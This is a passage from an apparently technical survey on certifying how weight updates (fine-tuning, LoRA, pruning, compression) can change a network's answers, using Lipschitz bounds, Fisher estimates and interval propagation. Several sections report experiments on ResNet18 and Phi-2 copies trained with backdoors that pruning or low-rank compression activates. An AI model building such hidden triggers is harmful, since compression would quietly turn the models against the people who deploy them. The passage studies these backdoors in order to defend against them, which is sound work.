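An answer with a margin of 1 provably survives if only the last eight layers change, but not if the last nine do.

For networks without activation functions, Evans and Tanner use a tighter factor. They multiply the later weight matrices together and take the spectral norm of the result, which accounts for cases where the directions one matrix stretches most are not the ones the next matrix stretches most. With ReLUs between the layers, this is not a valid worst-case bound. Two matrices can multiply to zero, but a ReLU between them can switch off some units and undo the cancellation. A proof then generally needs the product of the separate norms, or a finer analysis of which units can switch.

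In a transformer, the closest weight matrix before the last layer is the output matrix of the last feed-forward block. A change to it passes through the final normalization and then the last layer, and *Hista and Numca* gives a factor for each. The factor for a row of the last layer is the row's length. The factor for the normalization is its largest gain divided by the root-mean-square size of its input. A bound that covers all inputs has to use the largest gain divided by √ε instead. With gains of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the normalization factor for all inputs is 1,000. For a measured input of size 2 and a small update, it is about one half, so knowing the inputs can reduce this factor about 2,000 times.

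The effect of changing weights below an attention layer is harder to bound, because the change alters what later tokens receive from earlier ones. In *Hista and Numca*, the bound for attention has a factor equal to the square root of the number of tokens, which is 100 for a context of 10,000 tokens.

Normalization limits how far each logit can move in total. With gains of 1 and 4,096 features, each logit lies between −64 and 64 times the length of its row, however much the earlier layers change, so it can move by at most 128 times that length. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same fact to prove that such a network's output stays within a fixed range for all inputs. This bound is far smaller than the one it replaces, but for rows of length 1 it still allows any answer to flip.

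A layer with a smaller bound can still be more sensitive than one with a larger bound. Evans and Tanner estimated how large a change in each layer of the language model Phi-2 would be needed to alter the model's output, replacing the layers above it with their Jacobian. Later layers, such as layer 30, were more sensitive than earlier ones. Freezing the early layers therefore removes the largest terms from the product bound, but it may leave trainable the layers where a small change affects the output most.

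### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. For a matrix W, the addition is a scaled product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = (α/r) × BA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and the user chooses the scaling factor α and the rank r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million.

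The spectral norm of the addition is at most (α/r) × ‖B‖ × ‖A‖. If α is 32, r is 16, B has norm 0.1 and A has norm 1, the limit is 0.2. The true norm is lower if A's outputs miss the directions that B stretches most. Once training is over, nobody needs this limit, because the exact norm of BA follows from a calculation with r × r matrices. The limit matters for promises made before training, and those require caps on both factors. A cap on how far the factors move is not enough by itself. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) writes out the change in BA when the factors move by δB and δA:

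δB A + B δA + δB δA

The effect of moving one factor thus grows with the current size of the other.

Low rank alone does not limit the output change, because an adapter can be multiplied by a million without changing its rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that the size of the update depends mainly on the scaling factor α, not on the rank r. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) similarly separates a trained adapter into directions and the strength along each, then adjusts the strengths and keeps the directions.

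Low rank also does not rule out the worst update of a given size. For a single input, the update that attains the last-layer bound has rank one, since every row changes by a multiple of z. The update that erased the tiny network's margin in the first section had the same form. At a fixed Frobenius norm, low rank allows a more concentrated change, because the spectral norm of a rank-one update is as large as its Frobenius norm.

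Low rank restricts which inputs an adapter can affect. The adapter changes a layer's output only if the layer's input has a component along the rows of A. For a random vector of 4,096 entries, the component along 256 such rows typically has a quarter of the vector's length, and the component along 16 rows has a sixteenth. *LoRAtorio* (2025) argues that adapters therefore have little effect on inputs unlike their training data. This tends to hold but isn't guaranteed, because training adjusts the rows of A to respond to features the network uses, and unrelated inputs may share those features.

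Some LoRA variants build a norm limit into training. *DeLoRA* (Bini, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) splits BA into r rank-one pieces, divides each by its own norm and multiplies the sum by λ/r, so the Frobenius norm of the result cannot exceed λ. But training can adjust λ, which removes the guarantee in theory. Bini et al. report that the weights did not drift far in practice.

*Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) keeps the limit fixed. At rank one, the addition is 2s times the product of a column b and a row a, whose squared lengths are forced to add up to 1. Twice the product of the two lengths is then at most 1, so the addition's norm never exceeds s, whatever the data or learning rate. The general version caps each singular value (the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its principal directions) and can still reach every matrix that meets the caps.

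### What freezing costs in learning

Training only the last layer changes how the network combines its existing features, without creating new ones. If two inputs produce the same features z, they produce the same output for every choice of last-layer weights W.

Wang and colleagues measured forgetting in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted to read house numbers. Training only a new classification layer preserved accuracy on ImageNet but did poorly on house numbers. Plain LoRA learned to read house numbers well, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from around 80% to less than 10%. Norm-limited adapters did well on both tasks, and changing the limit improved accuracy on one while reducing it on the other. In this case, the size of the update mattered more for forgetting than the number of trainable weights.

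Evidence on whether adapters learn as much as full fine-tuning is mixed. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no distinguishable difference between training all 300 million weights of an image model and training adapters with 0.26% as many. The gap was 0.018 ± 0.060 on a score from 0 to 1, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and reports strong results from ranks as low as 1 and 4 but failure at high ranks. However, *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) finds that LoRA often falls behind full fine-tuning, especially when a model must learn a series of varied tasks. It attributes part of the shortfall to updates that concentrate in far fewer directions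 than their rank allows.

A norm cap need not reduce accuracy either, if it is loose. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics with adapters of rank 128 in all its linear layers. With a spectral norm cap of 1 on each adapter, the model solved 60.5% of a set of school-level problems at the best learning rate, compared with 58.3% for plain LoRA. But under a cap of 1, the output of a layer whose inputs have length 64 can move by up to 64, and later layers may amplify that change. In the last-layer example, a row change a hundred times smaller gave only a weak guarantee for a whole reply. These experiments therefore do not show that a language model can learn well under a cap tight enough to certify its behaviour. Adapters can also weaken safety training, as a later section describes, and methods that certify a whole region of weights have so far been most practical when only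 the final layer changes.

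## The smallest weight change that alters an answer

The bounds so far start from the size of an update and limit how far the output can move. Someone about to update a network may care more about the reverse question of how small a weight change could flip a given answer. A sensitivity bound gives a size below which no flip is possible, and any known flip gives a size at which one is possible, so the smallest change that flips the answer lies between the two. Estimates based on derivatives are often closer to this minimum than either limit, but they can be too high or too low.

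### First-order estimates

The quickest estimate comes from the Jacobian. If the margin changed exactly in proportion to the update, the cheapest way to erase it would be to move the weights directly against the margin's gradient (its vector of first derivatives). The distance needed would be

smallest flipping change ≈ margin / length of the margin's gradient

For the one-layer network in the first section, this gives the exact answer, 0.707. With more layers it is only an estimate. In the two-weight network with output u·v, where u = 2 and v = 3, a rival answer with a fixed logit of 12 would win by a margin of 6. The Jacobian (3, 2) has length 3.61, so the estimate is 6/3.61 ≈ 1.66. But a change of length 1.40, to about u = 3.10 and v = 3.88, is enough to produce a tie. If the rival's logit is 0 instead, the margin and the estimate stay the same, but a tie takes a change of length 2, which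 sets u to zero.

The Jacobian leaves out the product of the two weight changes, which is at most r²/2 for an update of length r. That bound is 1.4% of the largest first-order change at r = 0.1 and 23% at r = 1.66. The product also matters for small updates in directions where the first-order change is close to zero.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested the first-order estimate on the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each of 100 factual prompts, the experiment moved the weights of layer 10 along the gradient of one token's logit. The estimate closely matched the true change in the logit for steps up to length 0.01 but was inaccurate at 0.1. Fine-tuning may move the weights further than that. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, but only for training with a penalty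 for moving the weights away from their starting values. It also notes that in earlier experiments without this penalty, fine-tuning did not always behave linearly.

### Estimating KL divergence

For the KL divergence, the first-order term is always zero. The divergence is zero when the weights don't change and can never be negative, so its slope at the old weights must be zero. The leading term is therefore quadratic:

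KL divergence ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

*Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (Orr, Ribar and Luschi, 2025) derives this formula and shows that the matrix of second derivatives is the Fisher information matrix F. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) explains that F can be computed from the Jacobian of the logits and the old probabilities, and that the formula's error shrinks with the cube of the update's length. With only two tokens, the formula reduces to ½ × p(1 − p) × (first-order change in the logit gap)², where p is the old probability of either token.

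Suppose one token has logit u·v, again with u = 2 and v = 3, and the other has a fixed logit of 6. Both probabilities are then ½, and F is ¼ times the pairwise products of the Jacobian's entries, so its rows are (2.25, 1.5) and (1.5, 1). The table compares the estimate with the true divergence. The estimate in the third column uses only the diagonal of F, a common shortcut.

| Change in u and v | ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ | Diagonal only | True KL divergence |
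|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| +1, +1 | 3.13 | 1.63 | 2.31 |
| +0.2, −0.3 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.00045 |
| +2, −3 | 0 | 9.0 | 2.31 |

The estimate works well for the first update. It is too high for the second, and for the last it predicts no change, although the first token's probability falls from 50% to 0.25%. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) also notes that the quadratic estimate can be higher or lower than the true divergence for steering vectors, which engineers add to a model's activations.

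For large models, engineers have to use only the diagonal, because the full matrix for 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Orr and colleagues call ignoring the other entries a strong assumption, since nothing suggests that they are small. But they found that the diagonal predicted the KL divergence well when they added independent random noise to one weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B at a time. The average diagonal entry ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ in the least sensitive matrix to 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the most sensitive, and both matrices are in the first layer's attention. For the Gemma 3 models, the prediction was too high for some matrices in early layers.

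Independent noise is an easy test for the shortcut because the off-diagonal terms cancel on average. Fine-tuning changes many weights together, so those terms may not cancel. F is also an average over a data set, so the output can change a lot on a rare prompt even when the estimate is small. Fisher analyses of safety training, covered in a later section, share this limitation.

### The exact minimum for one layer

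Evans and Tanner derive an exact formula for the smallest change to a single layer that produces chosen new logits. It takes three steps:

1. Run the inputs through the old network and collect the activations that enter the layer as the columns of a matrix R.
2. Work backwards from the chosen logits to find how the layer's output has to change for each input. These changes form the columns of a matrix D.
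3. Find the smallest ΔW for which ΔW R = D. The answer is ΔW = D R⁺, where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a standard substitute for the inverse of a matrix that may not have one.

Any other update with the same effect on these inputs equals this one plus a matrix that sends every column of R to zero. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared Frobenius norms add, and the added matrix makes the update larger.

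For a single input with activations z, the size of the update is the length of the logit change D divided by the length of z. In the one-layer network with input (3, 4), a tie requires a logit change of length 3.54. The input has length 5, so the size of the update is again 0.707.

The formula also gives the smallest update that changes one answer while preserving others. If the update must leave both logits unchanged for the second input, whose activations are (−1, 3), it can act only on the part of (3, 4) at right angles to (−1, 3). That part has length 4.11, so the minimum rises to 3.54/4.11 ≈ 0.86. The minimum grows as the activations for the two inputs become more closely aligned. If the activations for the input whose answer must change are a weighted sum of those for the inputs whose logits must stay fixed, no update to this layer can meet both requirements.

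The second step requires the later layers to be *locally invertible*, meaning that small changes in the logits can be traced back to changes in the layer's output. Leaky ReLU preserves the information needed for this. Ordinary ReLU preserves it only while its inputs stay positive, and pooling discards information by replacing a group of activations with their maximum or average. With such layers, it may still be possible to find a change that produces the chosen logits, but its size is only an upper bound on the minimum.

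The formula is also limited to finding the smallest update for one chosen set of logits. In the last layer, the smallest weight change that flips the answer lowers the top logit and raises the competing logit by equal amounts. When an earlier layer changes, a different set of logits may require a smaller update, so the formula's result is not necessarily the smallest change that flips the answer.

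Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network with leaky ReLUs that sorts points in the plane into four classes. For one point, they calculated the minimum weight change for each layer, using equal and opposite logit changes as the target. They then trained each layer separately to flip the answer, trying three strengths of penalty on the size of the change. The table gives the smallest change that succeeded.

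| Layer | Calculated minimum | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

No weight change that flipped the answer was smaller than the calculated minimum, and in the last two layers training found changes within 7% of it. The gaps were larger in layers 1 to 3, probably because the penalties tried were widely spaced. In those layers, the weakest penalty allowed needlessly large changes, and the next weakest prevented any flip.

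No such formula exists for changes to several layers at once. Evans and Tanner prove only that allowing more layers to change never increases the minimum. The reduction can be small. In a toy example in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the smallest correction has a total size of 2.21 when one layer changes and 2.11 when two change.

### A bound for any layers

For changes to any layers, Evans and Tanner use the margin bound from the first section. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant in the weights, an update can flip the answer only if

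margin ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

so no update smaller than margin/(√2 × L) can do so. The factor √2 belongs to updates measured by the root of their summed squares. It becomes 1 if both weight and output changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values, and 2 if they are measured by the largest. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the same formula for changes to the input, and points out that a large margin says nothing about robustness unless L is known.

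Evans and Tanner applied the bound to ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They had trained it to contain a backdoor that pruning would activate. The original network correctly classifies images with a small white square in one corner, but the pruned network assigns them to a class of the attacker's choice. In networks trained this way, pruning 20% of the weights raised the attack's success rate from 12% to 96%.

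For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimate of L was about 564, which gives a radius of 2.55/(√2 × 564) ≈ 0.0032. Evans and Tanner then pruned increasing numbers of the smallest weights.

| Weights pruned | Size of change | Limit on margin loss | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

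At 10%, the limit is below the original margin, so the bound rules out a flip. The answer flipped at 17%, with a change about 29 times the radius.

The radius concerns the worst direction, and pruning follows a different one, so the factor of 29 doesn't measure how loose the bound is. At 17%, pruning reduced the margin by 5.38, or 7% of the limit. A random change of the same size would typically move the margin by only about 0.02, to first order, so pruning was far more harmful than noise, which was the aim of the training. But a change aimed at this margin might have flipped the answer at a size much closer to 0.0032. The experiment didn't include a search for the smallest change that flips the answer, and only such a search could show how much of the factor comes from slack in the bound and how much from pruning being milder than the worst case.

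Evans and Tanner also estimated how far the language model Phi-2 could be compressed without changing its answers. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with its closest approximation of lower rank, so a lower rank means a larger change. Phi-2's weight matrices have rank up to 2,560. Using the Jacobian-based version of their formula from the previous section, they estimated that compression to a rank of about 1,900 would leave the answers unchanged on the samples they examined. The margin bound gave a more conservative estimate of about 2,100.

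They describe the first figure as sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate. Neither figure is a safe compression level for Phi-2 in general. When they compressed one matrix in every block to rank 2,000 in a copy trained to contain a backdoor, the attack's success rate rose from 14% to 99.5%.

### Why the radius is not yet a guarantee

Evans and Tanner conclude that pruning less than 11% of ResNet18's weights provably cannot activate the backdoor for this image, given their assumptions and their estimate of L. The theorem is correct, but it requires an L that holds over the whole region in question, and they estimated L from the Jacobian only at the weights they observed.

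They used power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a trial direction until that direction converges to the one the Jacobian stretches most. About ten rounds were enough for stable results. Stopping early can make the estimate too low, which is the unsafe kind of error, but repeated runs differed by less than 0.2%, so this error is probably small.

Estimating L from the gradient at a single point is a more serious gap. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), which deals with changes to the input, notes that the gradient's length at one point is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the surrounding region. The estimate can be far too low when a ReLU is inactive at the old weights. Suppose a network outputs 100 × ReLU(w − 0.001) and its weight w is 0. The output and its derivative are both zero, so the estimate of L is zero and the estimated safe radius is infinite.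 Yet raising w to 0.01 produces an output of 0.9.

For ResNet18, a radius of 0.0032 is so small that the Jacobian may barely change within it, so the conclusion could well be true, but nobody has proved it. The tests of pruned networks don't prove it either, because they cover only those particular updates, not all updates of the same size.

Certificates built on local derivatives have failed before. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a counterexample to a published robustness certificate based only on the curvature of the loss. The certificate's derivation dropped the first-order term because the average gradient over the training data is zero at a minimum, but the gradients of individual examples can still be large and cancel out. In Opazo's example, the certificate guaranteed that no input change smaller than 0.0299 would raise the loss by more than 0.0001,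 but a change of 0.01 raised it by 0.0023.

### What would make it sound

As the first section explained, a proof needs the largest Jacobian length within the update's reach. In the two-weight network, that length is at most √13 + t at distance t from the old weights. Adding this up along a straight path of length r limits the output change to

√13 × r + r²/2

This stays below the margin of 6 as long as r is less than 1.39. The true minimum, with the rival's logit at 12, was 1.40, so the local estimate of 1.66 was too high. The guaranteed bound is close to the true minimum here because the rate at which the Jacobian can change is known exactly.

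Opazo repairs the failed certificate similarly, by restoring the first-order term and limiting the second derivative along the whole path. The repair covers changes to the features entering the last layer. In tests on five image classifiers, the median ratio of the new bound to the true rise in loss was 1.04 when the features moved by a hundred-thousandth of their length, 4.9 for a thousandth, and 38 for a hundredth. A sound local bound can therefore be nearly exact for very small changes but loosen quickly as they grow.

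For the weights of a deep network, the constants from multiplying layer norms are sound but usually far too large. Interval arithmetic can give smaller ones by using the actual limits on the weights in the region. If u lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and v between 2.9 and 3.1, the Jacobian's entries cannot exceed 3.1 and 2.1, so its length is at most about 3.74. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies the same idea to whole networks. Its forward pass bounds every activation, and its backward pass bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. The same calculation, applied to the margin instead of the loss, would supply the missing limit on L. However, the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, and *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the basic technique as sound but generally loose.

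Research on input changes suggests that bounds are tighter over small regions. As the region shrank, the certified bounds in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* came close to the length of the gradient at its centre, while a trivial bound stayed more than ten billion times larger. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that exact local Lipschitz constants are available only for small networks. It also notes that estimates from sampled gradients are tighter than certified bounds but carry no guarantee.

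Wurm extends the hardness result from the first section to uncertain weights. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network stays safe for every weight setting in a box is hard in general, even if the box shrinks as the network grows. The proof relies on weights that appear in two places, as in convolutional networks, so the case in which each weight appears only once remains open. Practical methods, such as interval arithmetic and splitting the box into smaller parts, are sound but incomplete.

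## Certifying a whole region of weights

Interval arithmetic can do more than limit a Jacobian. Applied to the whole network, it can prove that a specification holds for every weight setting in a *box*, a region that gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. Such a certificate needs no Lipschitz constant. It covers every update that stays inside the box, whatever data or training method produced it. (Someone who already has the new weights can instead compare the two networks directly, as the next section explains.)

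### Passing intervals through a network

*Interval bound propagation* runs a forward pass with an interval, a lower and an upper limit, in place of each number. Each layer receives an interval for every incoming activation and has one for every weight and bias. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. Adding the lower limits of a neuron's products and bias, and separately the upper limits, gives an interval for its total. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both endpoints gives the interval for the activation. If the last layer's lower limit for the top logit is above the upper limits for all the others, no choice of weights and biases within their intervals changes which logit is largest.

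For example, suppose every weight in the two-layer network from the section on layer norms may move by up to 0.1. Before any change, the first layer passes the input (3, 4) through unchanged, and the last layer, which follows a ReLU, has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0.5). The first hidden value is at least 0.9·3 − 0.1·4 = 2.3 and at most 1.1·3 + 0.1·4 = 3.7, and the second lies between 3.3 and 4.7. The top logit is then at least 1.9·2.3 + 0.9·3.3 = 7.34, and the other logit is at most 1.1·3.7 + 0.6·4.7 = 6.89. The margin is at least 0.45, so no update in the box changes the answer.

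Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use a faster formula that needs only ordinary matrix products. Let M and R hold the midpoints and half-widths of the weight intervals, and let m and r hold those of the incoming activations. Without biases, the neurons' totals lie within

M m ± (|M| r + R |m| + R r)

where |·| makes every entry positive. The calculation costs at most four times as much as a normal forward pass. It is slightly looser, and in the example it lowers the guaranteed margin from 0.45 to 0.17.

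### Where the slack comes from

The true worst margin in this box is 2.83. Interval propagation allows for a drop in the margin of 4.55, when the largest possible drop is 2.17. It overestimates the drop because it computes the lowest value of the top logit from the smallest hidden values and the highest value of the rival logit from the largest ones, although both logits depend on the same hidden values.

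In the simplest case, a hidden value h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts h from itself. The result is always 0, but interval propagation treats the two copies of h as unrelated, so it computes a lower limit of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and an upper limit of 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2.

In the two-layer example, subtracting one row of the last layer from the other before multiplying removes the problem. The difference between the rows is (1 ± 0.2, 0.5 ± 0.2), so the margin is at least 0.8·2.3 + 0.3·3.3 = 2.83. This bound is exact. The method works because nothing follows the last layer. Earlier in the network, a ReLU separates each layer from the next, so the two can't simply be merged.

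The slack compounds with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses stacks of random rotations, which preserve the length of every vector. If each of n inputs may vary by ±1, each output varies by about ±√(2n/π), however many layers there are. Interval propagation instead multiplies the computed width by about √(2n/π) at every layer. With 1,000 units and ten layers, the true range is about ±25 and the computed one about ±10¹⁴. The analysis covers uncertain inputs, but uncertain weights also produce intervals of activations, which widen in the same way in later layers.

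They tested a remedy, affine arithmetic, which records how each value depends on shared unknowns. If x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic places the sum of 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z between −5 and 9. Affine arithmetic cancels x and y first and finds the exact range, 1 to 3. It is exact for any number of linear layers with known weights. When the weights vary too, unknowns multiply each other, and those products need separate bounds that reintroduce some of the overestimate.

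### How small a certified box can be

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives an early method for certifying weight changes. When only one layer changes, the method bounds each later ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's total y can lie between −1 and 3, for instance, its ReLU output lies between ¾·y and ¾·(y + 1). Chaining these lines through the network bounds each logit by linear functions of the changed weights, and a formula gives the worst case of these functions over a box of weights. A search then finds the largest box in which the network's answer provably does not change. If several layers change, the method uses interval propagation from the second changed layer upwards.

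They compared the certified sizes with an attack that changes the network's answers for chosen images while trying to keep its answers for others the same. The table gives their results for a ten-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits, with one layer changed at a time.

| Changed layer | Certified change per weight | Largest weight change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
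| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

Between layers 10 and 7, the certified size falls about 4,000-fold, while the size of the attack falls by less than half. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from loose bounds, and Weng and colleagues also attribute it to bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers. No layers follow layer 10, so the bound there is exact for a single image. The ninefold gap between the certified size and the attack at that layer must have other causes, such as the attack also having to preserve other answers.

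The certified sizes were still useful for quantization. Weng and colleagues limited the rounding in each layer to the median certified size over 100 training images, which improved the accuracy of a quantized eight-layer network by around 10%. Because the limit is a median, it gives no guarantee for half of those images and is only a guide to each layer's sensitivity.

Some boxes are so large that even a better method could not certify high accuracy across them. In *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), adversarially chosen changes of at most 0.001 per weight cut a small photograph classifier's accuracy from 58.7% to 13.1%, so no sound method that bounds each example separately could certify more than 13.1% for that box. Training the network to be less sensitive to weight changes raised its accuracy under attack to 33.9% but lowered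 its normal accuracy to 51.1%.

### Keeping later learning inside the box

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) uses boxes in a training method, InterContiNet, for networks that learn several tasks in turn. After each task, InterContiNet stores a box in which accuracy on that task stays above a chosen level. Each new box must lie inside the previous one, so the earlier guarantees continue to hold. Boxes keep the calculation manageable because the overlap of two boxes is another box. The weights that suit a task can form a set of any shape, and finding where such sets overlap is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

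Training on each task has two phases. In the first, ordinary training moves the centre of the box, and a formula keeps the centre inside the old box. In the second, the centre stays fixed, and the box starts as large as the old one allows, then shrinks to reduce the worst-case loss. Shrinking stops once the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. If the actual accuracy is 95.3% and the fraction is 95%, the guaranteed accuracy is about 90.5%.

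A higher fraction gives a stronger guarantee but leaves later tasks less room. Actual accuracy can stay far above the guarantee. With a fraction of 5%, accuracy on the first task of a clothing-image test remained above 90% throughout.

One test of InterContiNet was Split-MNIST, in which a network learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time. In the easiest of its three versions, the network is given the pair each image belongs to. In a harder one, it only has to determine whether the digit is odd or even, and in the hardest it has to identify the digit with no hint. InterContiNet's average accuracy over the five pairs was 98.9%, 77.8% and 40.7% respectively. On Split-CIFAR-10, which uses photographs of ten kinds of object, the averages were 72.6%, 69.5% and 19.1%. Training on all the photographs at once gave 93.1%, 90.5% and 82.7%.

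For the photographs, Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to 10%. In the two easier versions the network chooses between two answers, so guessing scores 50% and a guarantee of at most 10% is vacuous. Their guarantees apply only to the training examples. The rule for when to stop shrinking uses a running average over recent batches. The method excludes batch normalization, a common component that rescales activations using statistics of the data, because nobody can know how later data will shift those statistics.

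In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) tried to make the boxes easier to train. They give each task a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and place a small box around it. A second network, the hypernetwork, turns an embedding into a full set of weights for the classifier, and interval propagation through the hypernetwork turns the small box into a box of weights. Training then involves far fewer intervals. With the task identity given at test time, HINT reached 90.9% accuracy on Split-CIFAR-10, compared with InterContiNet's 72.6%.

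If the tasks' small boxes overlap, a point in the overlap yields one set of weights for all the tasks. This approach reached only about 15% accuracy on a harder data set with 100 classes. The guarantee is also weaker, because the hypernetwork keeps changing as it learns new tasks. A penalty discourages changes to the weights it produces for old tasks but doesn't prevent them. Krukowski and colleagues accept that the guarantee lasts only while the penalty works, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not count the method as strictly sound.

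### A box around everything training can reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes a box that must contain the trained weights even if an attacker has tampered with some of the training data. It does not force training to stay in a box. The box starts as a single point, the initial weights. At each training step, the method bounds the gradient over all weights in the current box and all permitted changes to the data, then uses those bounds to update the box. Suppose a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient lies between −1 and 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. After the step, the weight lies between 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

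Sosnin and colleagues bounded the forward pass by extending the straight-line method to networks in which every weight is an interval. The resulting bounds aren't always tighter than those from interval propagation, because the order of multiplying interval matrices affects the widths of the resulting intervals. They tended to be tighter in deeper networks and looser in some small ones, so Sosnin and colleagues compute both and keep the tighter limit for each value.

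The box allows for the worst change to every weight at once, which no real data set could cause, and this slack grows with each training step. Useful guarantees therefore often need larger batches or less training than usual. One experiment fine-tuned only the dense layer of a network that detects disease in retinal scans. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's original accuracy as long as no more than about 600 of the 6,000 scans in each batch could have wrong labels.

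*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* uses boxes of this kind to bound how much a model's loss could change if someone replaced up to k training examples. When k equals the size of the data set, the box contains the weights that would result from training on any data set of that size, as long as the random choices made during training stay the same.

### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work in the other direction. They start from a specification, look for a large region of weights that satisfies it, and then confine every later update to that region. They call such a region a *locally invariant domain*. It must be connected, contain the current weights, and satisfy

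expected value of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every weight setting θ′ in the region

Here φ is a score for which lower is better, averaged over the inputs x and correct answers y that the specification covers. The experiments use one minus accuracy, so a δ of 0.1 requires an accuracy of at least 90%. If the current weights meet the specification, they form a valid domain on their own, but that domain permits no updates. Enlarging a domain cannot worsen the best result available on a new task and may improve it, so the aim is to find the largest one.

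Finding the largest domain of any shape is intractable. They therefore consider only boxes and replace the true worst-case error with the limit from interval propagation. The search adjusts the ends of every interval to increase

size of the box + λ × (δ − limit on the error)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for breaking the specification. The search alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ, which rises while the bound on the error exceeds δ and falls otherwise. A further step keeps the original weights inside the box.

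Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The search instead uses *soft accuracy*, the average probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The search may also finish slightly outside the limit. Neither the use of soft accuracy nor the overshoot affects soundness, because the certificate comes from a final round of interval propagation that uses the true specification.

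To enforce the certificate, the program moves any weight that would leave its interval to the nearest endpoint. If the interval runs from 1.9 to 2.1 and an update would set the weight to 2.4, the program sets it to 2.1. Doing this after every training step keeps the model inside the box under any optimizer and any data, including data chosen by an attacker. It does not protect against someone who can edit the weights directly. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same approach to reinforcement learning, where the certified region contains policies that meet a safety specification on the original task.

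When a model has learned several tasks, the safe region is the overlap of their boxes. If examples of the old tasks were stored, the search can also compute a new box around the current weights, which may give later training a larger safe region.

### Large boxes and useful boxes

A smaller box is often more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that let the network learn the next task best came early in the search. The search tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output and keep the intervals of more influential weights very narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during the search, certify each one, and pick the box closest to the proposed weights or the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

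They also tried fixing some weights in advance to concentrate the search on the rest. In the hardest version of Split-MNIST, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Fixing the 5% of weights most important to the first task raised this to about 39%. With some data from the second task, they could instead identify the 17.5% of weights most useful for it and fix the rest, which raised accuracy to 73%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points.

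They applied the method to every layer of a small network, with two convolutional layers and a dense one, on the full Split-MNIST sequence. In the hardest version, the method's accuracy was competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee. With 15,000 stored examples, it outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old data. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for the box. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, and plain training took 16.

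For Split-CIFAR-10, they trained a whole ResNet18 on the first task, then updated only its final linear layer. (An appendix describes the updated part as a small multi-layer classifier, but the rest of the network was frozen in either case.) When the task was to tell animals from other objects, the method was more accurate than the alternatives throughout, but its certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved.

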